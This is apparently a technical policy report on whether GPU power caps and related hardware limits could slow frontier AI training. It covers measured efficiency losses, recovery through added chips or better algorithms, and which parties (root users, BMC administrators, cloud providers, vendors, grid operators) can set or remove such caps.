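| H200 | Llama 3 8B, largest stable batch | 200 W | 29% | 24% |
| MI300X | Llama 3 8B, largest stable batch | 400 W | 53% | 76% |
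| H200 | Decode, 4B models, single requests or short answers | 280 W | 40% | at least 97% |
| H200 | Decode, 4B models, large batch and long answers | 280 W | 40% | 56% in the worst case |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 27B model, one request at a time | 400 W | 67% | about 100% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 27B model, one request at a time | 300 W | 50% | 32% |

A power cap that seems harmless during decode can be just above the level at which throughput drops steeply. The Blackwell card drew about 420 watts when serving one request at a time, so caps of 500 and 600 watts had no effect, and a 400-watt cap saved a little power without slowing it. At 300 watts, throughput fell by a factor of 3.1, and the server used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 watts.

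But when the same server received four requests per second, the 300-watt cap gave the lowest energy per token of any setting, 4% less than the 400-watt cap. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in the first case to a slower clock, but they don't explain why it didn't occur under the heavier load. Until somebody repeats the test, we can be more confident that the drop exists than about where it occurs.

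An older study, *From Words to Watts* (2023), found what looks like a milder effect when running the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on four A100 GPUs. It reported that lowering the power cap from 250 watts to 175 lengthened inference by 6.7% and reduced energy use by 23%, while lowering it to 150 watts lengthened inference by 19.5%. Zhao and colleagues later presented what seems to be the same experiment as a comparison with uncapped GPUs. An A100 can draw 300 or 400 watts, depending on the version, so using a 250-watt cap as the baseline may understate the slowdown.

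None of these studies measured prefill speed at a series of caps, but Ma and colleagues offer good indirect evidence. Their computing center limits its H200s to 600 watts. Under that limit, the main matrix operations ran at 1,500 to 1,600 megahertz in prefill and about 1,830 in decode, so even this mild cap probably slowed prefill. For a user, the wait before the answer starts would grow more than the time it takes to generate the answer. If prefill takes one second of a ten-second request and a cap halves its speed without slowing decode, the request takes eleven seconds.

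Ma and colleagues recommend locking the GPU clock to save energy during decode. At 780 megahertz, about 40% of the maximum, the GPU used 21 to 32% less energy for 1,000-token answers, and most configurations lost no more than about 1% of their throughput. One model stayed within 5% of its full throughput at 390 megahertz. Light decode is therefore hard to slow down with either a power cap or a locked clock.

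### From one GPU to a cluster

Most of these studies count only the energy that the GPUs use. The energy per token for the whole server is

$$E = \frac{P_{\text{GPU}} + P_{\text{other}}}{r}$$

where *r* is the number of tokens per second and *P*<sub>other</sub> is the power of the CPUs, memory, fans, network cards and power supplies. A cap on the GPUs lowers *P*<sub>GPU</sub> and *r* but hardly changes *P*<sub>other</sub>. The rest of the server keeps running at nearly the same power, and for longer.

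Luo and colleagues used separate sensors to measure each part of a server with two GPUs. Everything except the GPUs used 41 to 45% of the energy and drew about 520 to 620 watts. When Mayr and colleagues looked for the most efficient cap, they added only an estimated 100 watts per server for everything else, so the cap they found is probably too low for a complete server.

The effect is large enough to turn a saving into a loss. Take the eight-GPU server from earlier, with 5.6 kilowatts for the GPUs and 4.4 for everything else, and assume that the 4.4 stay fixed. With the measured Llama training speeds, the energy per token compared with an uncapped server is:

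| GPU and cap | Counting only the GPUs | Counting the whole server |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 400 W | 70% | 93% |
| H100, 200 W | 89% | 187% |
| H200, 600 W | 93% | 99% |
| H200, 400 W | 87% | 116% |
| H200, 200 W | 109% | 230% |

For the whole server, the 30% saving on the H100 shrinks to 7%. On the H200, the 400-watt cap saves 13% of the GPUs' energy but raises the server's total by 16%. In practice, the fans would slow somewhat and the power supplies would lose less energy, so the real results should be slightly better. Cooling outside the server would also need less power. Storage and network switches would need as much power as before, and they too would run for longer.

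A power cap can slow a large training run more than it slows the average GPU, because GPUs of the same model respond differently to the same cap. When Ujeniya and colleagues set the same cap on 16 GPUs, the GPUs drew nearly identical power but ran the matrix program at considerably different speeds, and their efficiency varied most at 300 watts and below. One H200 used about 10% more power for its memory than the others at every cap. A synchronous job runs at the speed of its slowest GPU, so if a cap leaves the average GPU at 80% of full speed and the worst at 72%, the job runs at about 72%. A group of 10,000 GPUs will almost certainly include some that slow down more under a cap than any in a group of 16.

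Time spent on communication, by contrast, reduces a cap's effect on training speed. In the earlier example, each training step took eight seconds of computing and two of communication. A cap that slows computing to 82% of its uncapped speed stretches the eight seconds to 9.8 but does not change the communication time, so the job keeps 85% of its speed.

How developers divide the work also matters. Zhang, Strati and Klimovic (2026) studied this at ETH Zurich in *Characterizing Energy and Performance for Distributed Training of Large Language Models*, changing the GPUs' clock frequency instead of their power cap. They first trained OPT-350M, a small language model, on one A100 at clocks from 1,410 megahertz down to 240. As the clock fell, time per step rose steadily, while energy fell to a minimum at an intermediate clock and then rose, the same pattern as with power caps.

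Zhang and colleagues then used eight A100s in two servers to compare several ways of splitting the job. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. The GPUs are almost always busy, so a slower clock lengthened training substantially. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, so GPUs sometimes wait for one another. A slower clock can use up this waiting time. If a GPU computes for six seconds and waits for two, slowing it to 75% makes the computing take eight seconds, and the job finishes no later. The researchers slowed the least busy GPUs first and then the rest.

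At full clock speed, a data-parallel arrangement was the fastest and used the least energy. At lower clock speeds, a slower pipeline arrangement used less energy than the data-parallel one. Measuring one arrangement therefore doesn't settle how much performance a cap would take away, because developers could reorganize the job once the cap was in place. They probably couldn't recover all the lost performance, since GPUs left waiting were already wasted capacity.

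Zhao and colleagues warn that users who notice slower jobs might request more GPUs, which could cancel or even reverse the energy savings from power caps.

### Missing measurements

In these experiments, researchers varied the power or clock speed of training jobs that used at most eight GPUs each. The MIT study covered many more GPUs, but in thousands of separate jobs, and the 16 GPUs at Erlangen ran the test programs independently. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of GPUs together, so predicting the effect on such a run requires combining single-server results with assumptions about slow chips, communication and how the work is divided. Meta, which adjusts caps across 83,000 GPUs at one site, presumably has far better data.

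Results near the minimum cap are sparse too. Mayr, Ujeniya and their colleagues tested the H100 and H200 at 200 watts, the lowest value in Nvidia's example configuration for an eight-GPU H100 server. The only language model they trained at that cap had 8 billion parameters, and the caps they tested in training it were 100 watts apart in the range where speed changes fastest.

The effect of power caps on the newest chips is the largest unknown. The only Blackwell measurements here come from one server with two workstation-class cards running inference. They are weak evidence about training on the GB200 and GB300 racks that companies now install, where each GPU can draw 1,000 watts or more and has much faster memory. The H200 lost more speed than the H100 because its memory took a larger share of the power, but a higher power limit might offset that on a GB300. Mayr and colleagues list Blackwell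 and multi-server training as next steps and have published their benchmark code, so an operator with one of these racks could test this fairly easily.

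## How well a limit in watts limits computation

Halving the power of every GPU in a large four-week training run would extend the run to about seven weeks. The developer could recover the lost time within the cap by adding GPUs, buying more efficient ones or improving the training method. A limit in watts therefore slows computation for a while, but it doesn't restrict the total amount used to train a model.

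### From watts to FLOP

Dividing a chip's speed in FLOP/s by its power in watts gives the number of operations it performs per joule. With this efficiency, the earlier formula for total computation becomes

$$C = n \cdot P \cdot \eta(P) \cdot t$$

where *η(P)* is the number of operations per joule at power *P*, and *n* and *t* are again the number of chips and the running time. In the earlier example, 100,000 GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s at 700 watts complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days. Each GPU performs 5.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per joule, and together they use 49 gigawatt-hours.

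An authority that knew only the electricity use could not calculate the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP from it. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100's efficiency as up to 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, based on its peak speed. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and the GPUs in the example reach about 40% of it. But the authority would have to allow for GPUs running at peak speed, in which case 49 gigawatt-hours would support 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With Meta's MTIA chip, which Epoch AI puts at up to 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, the same electricity could support 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A limit in watts therefore gives only a loose upper bound on computation, and the bound depends on the chip.

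### The training run at half power

The example GPU from earlier keeps 75% of its clock speed at half power, so the run would take 39 days. Measurements on H200s suggest a larger loss of speed.

The best data come from Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues' *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026). They trained language models of 21 to 71 billion parameters on 8 to 32 H200s, with caps from 200 to 700 watts, in 131 half-hour runs. They work for Emerald AI, which wants data centers to use less power when the grid is short of it, so they have an interest in finding that training tolerates caps well. Their results are still less favorable to caps than the 75% figure.

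Each job's score is the percentage of power saved divided by the percentage of speed lost, averaged over all the caps. A job that used 20% less power and ran 10% slower at every cap would score 2. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and 1.43 for pre-training mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their sub-networks on each token. If those ratios held at half power, dense models would keep 61% of their speed and mixture-of-experts models 65%.

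The true figures are probably a little lower, because mild caps have higher ratios than deep ones and pull the average up. Colangelo and colleagues also published the scores without the 300- and 400-watt measurements, so we can work out what those two caps contributed. For the four dense models they pre-trained on eight GPUs, the ratio at 300 and 400 watts averages about 1.1, which implies that the models kept about 54% of their speed at half power. For mixture-of-experts pre-training, the ratio is about 1.3, which implies 61%.

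We therefore use 60% from here on. At that rate the run takes 48 days, 19 more than without the cap. The right figure for H100s is less certain. The Erlangen measurements imply 70% or more at half power, but when Colangelo and colleagues repeated six of their jobs on H100s, the scores differed from the H200 scores by a median of only 3.5%. The H100s at Erlangen have unusually slow memory, which leaves more power for arithmetic and may explain part of the disagreement.

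### Recovering the lost speed

The simplest response to a power cap is to wait. A delay of 19 days matters in a close race between companies, but it would rarely make a developer abandon a model. Longer runs would be delayed more. For example, a 90-day run would take 150 days.

A developer that wants to finish sooner can add GPUs under the same cap. At 60% of full speed, it needs 167,000 GPUs instead of 100,000 to finish in 29 days. At 75%, it needs a third more GPUs. Making up the lost speed this way is getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold rises by about 49% a year, so the same computing power costs about a third less each year.

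A single developer could offset a cap by buying extra chips, but not all developers could do so at once, because chip factories can't quickly raise their output by two-thirds. If the world's total capacity grows at the same 2.5-fold yearly rate as recent chip sales, a worldwide cap that removed 40% of that capacity would set it back by about seven months.

Lower numerical precision is another way to get more speed from the same watts. Nvidia's H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and each 8-bit operation takes less energy. A developer who trained in 16 bits could switch most of the work to 8, but some steps need the higher precision, so the run would not become twice as fast. Assuming it became 1.4 times as fast, it would take 34 days under the cap instead of 48. The FLOP count would stay the same, so both runs would count equally toward a legal threshold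 in FLOP. A developer can make this switch only once, and one that already trains in 8 bits has nothing more to gain from it.

More efficient chips bring a steadier gain. Epoch AI found that the leading chips perform about 40% more operations per joule each year. At that rate, a developer that replaced all its GPUs with the leading chips, and ran them at the same wattage, would regain its old speed after 18 months. A developer that kept its installed GPUs would gain nothing.

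Better algorithms help even on old hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast they reduce the computation needed for a given result. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for training halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Gundlach and colleagues used prices to arrive at about threefold, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made an informed guess of about fourfold. These estimates don't measure the same thing, so their agreement is partly coincidence. At threefold a year, algorithms would make up for the cap in less than six months.

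| Response | Cap leaves 60% of speed | Cap leaves 75% of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Run longer | 48 days instead of 29 | 39 days instead of 29 |
| Add GPUs under the same cap | 67,000 more | 33,000 more |
| Replace all chips, gaining 40% a year | Recovers in 18 months | Recovers in 10 months |
| Improve algorithms threefold a year | Recovers in 6 months | Recovers in 3 months |
| Both improvements together | Recovers in 4 months | Recovers in 2 to 3 months |

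The algorithm rows assume that algorithms keep improving at the old pace. Progress might slow, because a cap on all of a company's hardware also slows its experiments, but it is unclear by how much.

### Falling behind an uncapped developer

The recovery times compare a capped developer with its own past. An uncapped competitor would also improve its chips and algorithms over the same period and move ahead, so a capped developer's recovery doesn't mean that the cap has stopped working.

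Suppose two developers buy the same chips and use the same methods, but one has to run every chip at half power. The capped developer always has 60% of the other's speed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year. On that trend, the capped developer reaches each new scale about four months after the other. The lag stays the same as long as the authority extends the cap to each new generation of chips.

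A fixed limit on a site's total watts prevents its power capacity from growing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Suppose an authority froze one site at its current power while a competitor's site, starting with the same power, kept growing at that pace. The freeze would make no difference on the first day. After one year the frozen site would have 43% of the competitor's power, and after two years 19%. If both sites used the same chips, their computing speeds would differ by about the same ratio. The frozen site would still become about 40% faster each year as its owner replaced the chips with newer ones.

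The owner could respond to a freeze on one site by building a second and dividing a training run between them. A freeze would therefore have to cover all of the owner's sites.

### A cap per GPU or a cap per site

A cap on each GPU can increase total computation if a developer has plenty of chips but little power. Counting only the GPUs, 100,000 at 700 watts and 200,000 at 350 watts both draw 70 megawatts. If each GPU keeps 75% of its speed at half power, the larger group works 1.5 times as fast and finishes the training run in 19 days. If each keeps 60%, the larger group works 1.2 times as fast and finishes in 24 days.

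Much of this gain disappears when we count the rest of the server. In the eight-GPU server from earlier, everything except the GPUs draws 4.4 of the 10 kilowatts, so the original 100,000 GPUs need 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. With the GPUs at half power, each server draws 7.2 kilowatts, and the same 125 megawatts can run about 139,000 GPUs rather than 200,000. Together they do 104% of the original work if each GPU keeps 75% of its speed, and 83% if each keeps 60%.

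When a site's power budget is fixed, capping each GPU raises total computation only if it lowers the whole server's energy use per unit of work. Based on the Erlangen measurements, a 400-watt cap would allow about 8% more computation with H100s and 14% less with H200s.

Ding, Antepara and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran seven scientific and AI programs on a server with four A100 GPUs, which account for 1,600 of the server's 2,340 watts. In *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput*, they claim that a computing center could get 1.8 times the throughput from the same maximum power by choosing the best cap for each program and buying more servers.

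Ding and colleagues' own measurements don't support a gain that large. With the best cap for each program, the servers kept 85% of their performance on 63% of the power, or about 1.35 times the performance per watt. Their worked example may explain part of the difference. They compare one uncapped server with two capped servers that each use about half the power and take twice as long per task. The two capped servers together finish tasks at the same rate as the uncapped one, but Ding and colleagues count this as a doubling of throughput.

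AI training gains less from power caps than the average program does. The best cap for training a GPT-3-type model was 250 watts per GPU, the highest that Ding and colleagues chose for any of the seven programs. In a matrix-multiplication test, which responds to caps in a similar way, the same limit reduced speed by 14% and raised the work done per watt by 16%. A developer short of power could therefore expect perhaps 10 or 15% more training from capped GPUs. It would already have a commercial reason to cap them, so a law requiring those caps would not slow it.

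A limit on the whole site leaves less room for such gains. Suppose an authority cuts the 125-megawatt site's power to 62.5 megawatts. The owner has to turn some servers off, because with all of them on, their other parts would leave only 75 watts for each GPU, far below the lowest cap the GPUs accept. With H100s, the best choice is to keep about 8,200 of the 12,500 servers on and cap their GPUs at 400 watts, which preserves 54% of the original speed. With H200s, the best choice preserves about 51%. The training run then takes 54 to 57 days.

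Halving the site's power cuts its computation roughly in half, at least until the owner installs better chips. Halving only the GPUs' power cuts computation by 40% but electricity use by only 28%.

### Which work slows down

An authority concerned about frontier models would want to slow only their training, but a power cap slows compute-bound work, which includes most pre-training and also a good deal of science. In the Berkeley tests, a molecular simulation slowed under caps much as GPT-3 training did. Two particle-physics programs and a model that learns to recognize storms in climate data barely slowed until the caps became severe, because all three depend mostly on memory speed.

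Fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a finished model to a narrower task, can also lose relatively little speed under a power cap. Colangelo and colleagues found a median score of 2.1 for fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models, which implies that such jobs keep about 76% of their speed at half power. The median comes from only four jobs, though, and each trained only a small set of added parameters.

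The Erlangen tests showed that a cap hardly slows light decode. This is good for chatbot users, but it also means that a cap does little to restrain an existing model that works on its own around the clock. Decode is now part of training too. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, and the developer adjusts it according to which answers succeed. The model may write long answers in large batches, and Ma and colleagues found that a cap can slow this kind of decode. None of these studies tested reinforcement learning itself, so a cap could slow it hardly at all, about as much as it slows pre-training, or by some amount in between.

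Owners can also shift the effect of a limit on a whole server or site, because they decide how to divide the power within it. *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference (2026)* examines a server with a budget of 4,800 watts for eight AMD MI300X GPUs that need 6,000 at full power. Some of the GPUs handle prefill and others decode. Low power reduces performance more in prefill than in decode, so the proposed system divides the watts unevenly between the two groups.

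Colangelo and colleagues simulated a similar approach for training, dividing a 30% power cut among 100 jobs according to each job's speed and predicted sensitivity. Compared with equal percentage cuts, this recovered 63% of the speed that a planner with perfect information could have recovered. Their rule maximizes the total number of tokens processed. An owner with one important training run would more likely exempt that run and make the whole cut from the other jobs. If the run used 70% of the site's power, a 20% cut to the site would not have to slow it.

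The authority also could not easily cap only the sites that train large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers it difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements such as power consumption when a well-funded state is trying to hide it. Power use does give some indication of the workload. *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes training as using nearly all the power a data center sets aside for it and inference as leaving much more unused, but an owner could imitate either pattern.

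### Other limits on computing

**Switching servers off.** An authority can also reach 60% of the original speed by turning off 40% of the servers. In our example, this saves more electricity than halving the GPUs' power, because the remaining 7,500 servers draw 75 megawatts, while 12,500 servers with capped GPUs draw 90. An inspector can also check it more easily, since a server without power cannot compute. The authority can choose which machines to turn off and spare a hospital's servers, if it knows which ones they are. Every job on the machines it turns off still stops.

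Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between chips one of the more promising ways to rule out large training runs. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a very slow connection to the outside. Prompts and answers are small enough to pass through this connection. Training across many such groups requires them to exchange gradients (the corrections each group calculates for the model's parameters), which are far larger.

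If a model has a trillion parameters and the correction to each takes two bytes, each exchange transfers 2 trillion bytes. Over a connection that carries 10 million bytes per second, enough for several million tokens of text, one exchange takes more than two days. A normal training run makes many thousands of exchanges. A group of 128 GPUs working alone at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s each would need 62 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

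Unlike a power cap, this limit can restrict the size of a single run while leaving ordinary inference at full speed. But developers are learning to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, and Scher and Thiergart list such distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. In reinforcement learning, separate groups could also get around the limit by writing answers and sending them out as text. The approach probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would need access to the data centers and would have to keep monitoring them.

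The most precise controls exist only in simulation. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton propose slowing AI by restricting parts of a GPU's memory system. They want a response to a dangerous AI system that is milder than shutting down the chip and that no software can undo. They simulated an A100 running the main calculations of language-model inference and cut one resource at a time, down to an eighth of its normal level.

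Several of the cuts affected prefill and decode differently. The L2 cache is fast memory that all of a GPU's cores share. Prefill reuses the data in it many times, so shrinking the usable cache to an eighth of its size reduced prefill speed by 80% and decode speed by only 3%. Decode reuses little data but often waits for data to arrive, so making each cache request take eight times as long reduced decode speed by 80% and prefill speed by 3%. An authority could choose which phase to slow by choosing which cut to make, while a power cap affects mainly prefill.

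Each of the four controls that Ma and Forzani recommend would need at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, a negligible addition to a GPU. The slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to reach full effect, less than a tenth of a millisecond at the A100's clock speed. The controls also slowed fewer than half of the six other programs in the test, whereas turning off cores slowed nearly all of them.

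These results are promising but narrow. The six programs were samples that Nvidia supplies for programmers, and a scientific program built on large matrix multiplications would probably slow down as much as prefill does. The researchers did not simulate training, but its arithmetic resembles that of prefill, so the controls that slow prefill would probably slow training too. Above all, the controls have to be built into the chip at the factory, so they can't be added to the millions of GPUs already in use.

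The table applies each limit to the same training run. It assumes that training responds to the cache controls as prefill does.

| Limit | Training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Decode | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 days | Full speed | – |
| Every GPU at half power | 48 days | Almost unchanged in light use | A setting on existing GPUs |
| 40% of servers off | 48 days | 40% less capacity | Control of the power supply |
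| Slow links between groups of 128 GPUs | 62 years for one group | Almost unchanged | Changes to the network and inspections |
| L2 cache cut to an eighth | 145 days | 3% slower | New chips |
| L2 cache delay raised eightfold | 30 days | 80% slower | New chips |

### Delay without a ceiling

Like every limit on speed, even the deepest cut to the cache only makes the training run take longer. At full power, the 100,000 GPUs can perform 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a year, enough for 12 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At half power, they can perform 7.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, enough for seven such runs, and would pass the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in less than five days.

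A cap on each GPU delays computation, giving an authority time that it might use to test a model or negotiate an agreement. The delay lasts only until the owner can get more GPUs, so the cap works best together with a limit on the site's total power or on chip purchases.

To limit computation through electricity, an authority would have to limit energy over a fixed period. On H100s, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes at least 20 gigawatt-hours, assuming peak efficiency as the worst case. Over a year, that averages 2.3 megawatts, or about 3,200 H100s at full power. To comply, the owner in our example would have to cut GPU power by 97%, far more than the cap floor allows, so most of the machines would have to be off. The authority would also have to lower the allowance by almost 30% a year as chips become more efficient, and count the energy the owner used at every site.

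## Who can set, change or remove the limit today

A company that owns and runs its servers can normally remove any power cap on them. Nearly all of these caps are settings protected by the password for either the server's operating system or its BMC, and the owner has both. Other parties have only a few ways to limit the hardware against the owner's wishes. Server makers and GPU vendors can build limits into their firmware, and a power company can reduce or cut the supply. A cloud company keeps some of an owner's rights over the hardware it rents out, so it can hold a customer to a cap.

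The table ranks the parties from the narrowest reach to the widest.

| Party | Works through | Can change | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud tenant | A virtual machine's operating system | At most, the in-band GPU limit and clocks | The cloud company's out-of-band limit |
| Server administrator | The server's own operating system | In-band GPU limits and clocks, often the server-wide cap | GPU limits set through the BMC |
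| BMC administrator | The management network | Server-wide caps, out-of-band GPU limits, power on and off | The range that the firmware accepts |
| Data-center operator | Central software and breakers | All of the above on every machine | The same range, and the site's power supply |
| Server maker | BMC and startup firmware | Which controls exist, and when the power brake engages | The owner has to install updates |
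| GPU vendor | GPU firmware and drivers | The range of limits that a card accepts | The owner has to install updates |
| Grid operator or utility | Contracts, law and switchgear | The whole site's supply | Cannot choose which chips slow down |

### Root rights and the BMC

Setting a GPU's power limit or locking its clocks on Linux still requires root (administrator) rights, according to NVIDIA's May 2026 manual for nvidia-smi. Anyone with those rights can also delete or edit the script that restores a limit after each restart, such as the example published by Lambda, a company that sells and rents out GPU servers.

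Root can often change the server-wide cap too. Intel's *Data Center Manageability Interface Specification*, the first version of the DCMI standard, requires a server to accept DCMI commands from its operating system over a local channel, as well as over the network. Network users have to log in to the BMC, but the specification lists no authentication for the local channel. A root user without a BMC password could turn off the cap from the operating system, unless the manufacturer or the BMC's administrator has restricted that channel.

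A GPU limit set through the BMC is harder to override. According to NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping*, a GPU on one of the company's eight-GPU boards has three limits: the maximum in its own firmware, the in-band limit set with nvidia-smi and the out-of-band limit set through the BMC. The lowest one applies, so root can't raise a GPU on these boards above the BMC limit.

In the Nvidia user forum thread *Cannot set GraceHopper PowerCap over 700W*, a user named Enrico could not raise the power limit on a Supermicro server with nvidia-smi, even with root access. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC) had a separate limit of 700 watts, and Enrico did not know who had set it. After he used the BMC administrator's password to raise that limit to 900 watts, he could also set the limit to 900 watts with nvidia-smi.

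### Privilege levels on the BMC

DCMI divides the BMC's users into three levels. A User can read the server's status but change nothing. An Operator can give all commands except those that reconfigure the out-of-band connection, such as disabling a channel or changing other users' rights. An Administrator can give any command, including one that disables the channel it arrived on.

The first version of the standard required Administrator rights for every power command, even reading the power. Intel's 2010 errata require only Operator rights to switch a limit on or off. On a server that follows the errata, a technician who needs Operator access for routine work can also switch off the limit.

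The permissions needed to change the limit vary by manufacturer. On Oracle's servers, only users with the Admin role can change it, according to *Set SP Power Target Limit Properties*, and Oracle ships the servers with the limit off. openUBMC has a separate power-management privilege, which a company could give to only one team. EnGenius' *Setting Power and Resource Policies* describes a web page where administrators define Intel Node Manager policies. Lenovo says the BMC on its servers can turn off Node Manager's native commands. This blocks one way to control the cap, but the DCMI commands and the GPU limits still work.

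The commands for removing a cap are as simple as those for setting one. Lenovo's *PATCH* documents a Redfish setting for each GPU's power limit that an administrator can switch between "Manual" and "Disabled". HPE's *Standard Rack Node Power Management* tells administrators of its Cray supercomputers to reset a server to its default maximum by sending a limit of zero. In Node Manager, a limit of zero instead throttles the server as far as possible. An authority that sent a limit of zero to a mixed fleet in an emergency could therefore slow some servers and return others to their default maximum.

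All these levels distinguish between staff of a single organization. If a regulator set a cap through its own account on a company's BMCs, the company's BMC administrator could lower the regulator's rights, delete the account or raise the limit. An account is useful to an outsider only if the owner doesn't have a more powerful one.

### Rented and owned hardware

A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer but shares the physical server with others. Customers who rent whole GPUs and have root rights inside the virtual machine may be able to set the power limit and clocks themselves because, as Patel and colleagues described, the cloud company usually gives up in-band control. On hardware like Nvidia's eight-GPU boards, these customers still can't override a lower limit that the company sets through the BMC.

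Customers can also rent part of a GPU. When Patel and colleagues surveyed the options, Nvidia offered no way to set the power of each virtual machine on a shared GPU. The parts of a divided GPU share a clock, so a cap meant for one customer would slow the others too. This matters little for frontier training, which uses thousands of whole GPUs.

In bare-metal rental, the customer gets an entire physical server with no virtual machine. GigaGPU, a British hosting company, advertises such servers with full root access, which gives the customer all the in-band rights of an owner. The customer may also be able to send commands to the BMC from the operating system, so a provider that wants its caps to last has to close that local channel. The provider usually keeps the BMC password and the management network, and always has physical access to the machines.

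A company that runs its servers in its own building has both passwords and controls the building. If a company puts its servers in a rented hall instead, the landlord can meter the power, charge for excess use and open the breakers to shut the servers off, but can't slow them down because it has neither password.

| Arrangement | In-band GPU limit | BMC and out-of-band limit | Who can hold whom to a cap |
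|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with whole GPUs | Tenant, if the provider allows it | Provider | Provider can cap tenant |
| Bare-metal rental | Tenant | Provider, if it closes the local channel | Provider can cap tenant |
| Owned, in a rented hall | Owner | Owner | Landlord can only cut the power |
| Owned, in the owner's building | Owner | Owner | Nobody inside the site |

Cloud companies could cap power for many AI developers today without new hardware. A government would need their cooperation or a legal order, and customers who had paid for full speed would want compensation. This fails when the cloud company is also the developer. Google, for example, would have to cap itself, because it trains frontier models on its own hardware.

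A large operator has a BMC administrator's rights on all its machines, but its central tools work only with suitable firmware and hardware. On the GB200, NVIDIA's Domain Power Service requires BMC firmware version 25.0.0 or later. HPE's command for capping several servers at once fails unless they all offer the same controls.

### Limits from server makers

A server maker decides which power controls its customers get. According to HPE's *Node Card Power Management*, administrators have to enable power limiting on each server, which may require buying an extra licence from its manufacturer. A law requiring owners to cap their servers might first have to make manufacturers unlock the feature.

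Server firmware can also slow GPUs without the owner's consent. Mike (2021), a user of Dell's forum, put V100 GPUs into a Dell C4130 server that did not support them. By his account, the BMC did not find the GPUs in its tables of power data, so it engaged the power brake, which cuts the clock by half or more. The same GPUs and carrier board ran normally in the newer C4140. The reply he received on the forum included no command to change this behavior.

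The firmware was presumably meant to protect the server from a part with unknown power needs, but the result comes close to an enforced cap. Mike owned or at least administered the machine, and the settings available to him did not lift the restriction. He could still move the GPUs to another server, and an AI developer could do the same if only some server models had the restriction.

The power brake can also affect supported GPUs. In Dell's article about poor performance on a server with H100s, the brake is inactive after an update to the BIOS, the server's startup firmware. A manufacturer could in principle release an update that activates the brake, but the owner would have to agree to install it and might be able to return to the earlier version.

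### Limits from the GPU vendor

Modern Nvidia GPUs run only firmware that the company has cryptographically signed, so an owner can't simply write a version that accepts a wider range of power limits. This is the strongest limit on today's hardware, though it mostly prevents owners from going above the rated power.

Owners sometimes find the range narrower than they expected. In *RTX 6000 Pro Server power limit of 450W instead of expected 600W*, a forum post from September 2025, a user with good cooling and full rights over the server reports that nvidia-smi would not raise a new Blackwell card above 450 watts, because that was the card's listed maximum. In another post, *A100-SXM-80GB A100 Enforced Power Limit different from server to server*, about ten of 30 servers held their GPUs to 350 watts although the software limit was 400. Neither post establishes the cause, so the lower limits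 could be faults or protective settings rather than choices by Nvidia.

A driver update can stop people from changing the power limit on a GPU they already own. In *How to Change Power Limit for Nvidia GPU on Laptop*, elight (2024) complains that newer drivers no longer allow this change on a laptop GPU, and asks for a solution that doesn't involve going back to an older driver. An owner who cared more about this control than the new driver's speed could presumably have kept the old driver.

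Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate cards are the best-known case of a vendor restricting what its customers could compute. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and do them at about half speed, while games would run normally. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers instead of miners. It later extended the restriction to new versions of several other models but did not slow cards it had already sold.

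The restriction relied on a check between the driver, the card's firmware and the chip. In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the restriction from the RTX 3060. Miners then found partial workarounds, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash offered software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the restriction no longer had a purpose.

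A power cap would be simpler for a vendor to build, because the GPU would not have to recognize any particular calculation. But an AI developer has at least as much to gain as a miner from removing a limit, and far more money and engineering skill. The episode also supports the view that vendors can more easily restrict new products than those already sold. Customers install drivers to get better performance, so they would have good reason to refuse one that slowed their hardware.

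### What a grid operator can demand

A grid operator can limit a data center's power without access to its computers. It tells the site to reduce its demand, and the owner chooses how. If the owner refuses, the utility can disconnect the site.

Most customers have firm service, meaning the utility supplies them at all times except in an emergency. *Standby, or Stand Firm? (Part 2)*, an October 2025 article from the Foundation for American Innovation, compares this with flexible service, in which a customer agrees to reduce demand when the grid is short of power, usually in return for an earlier connection or lower charges. The contract limits the total hours of reduction, sets how much notice the grid operator must give and the order in which customers must reduce demand, and provides for basic verification. Firm customers can also volunteer for demand response, which pays them to cut demand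 at particular times.

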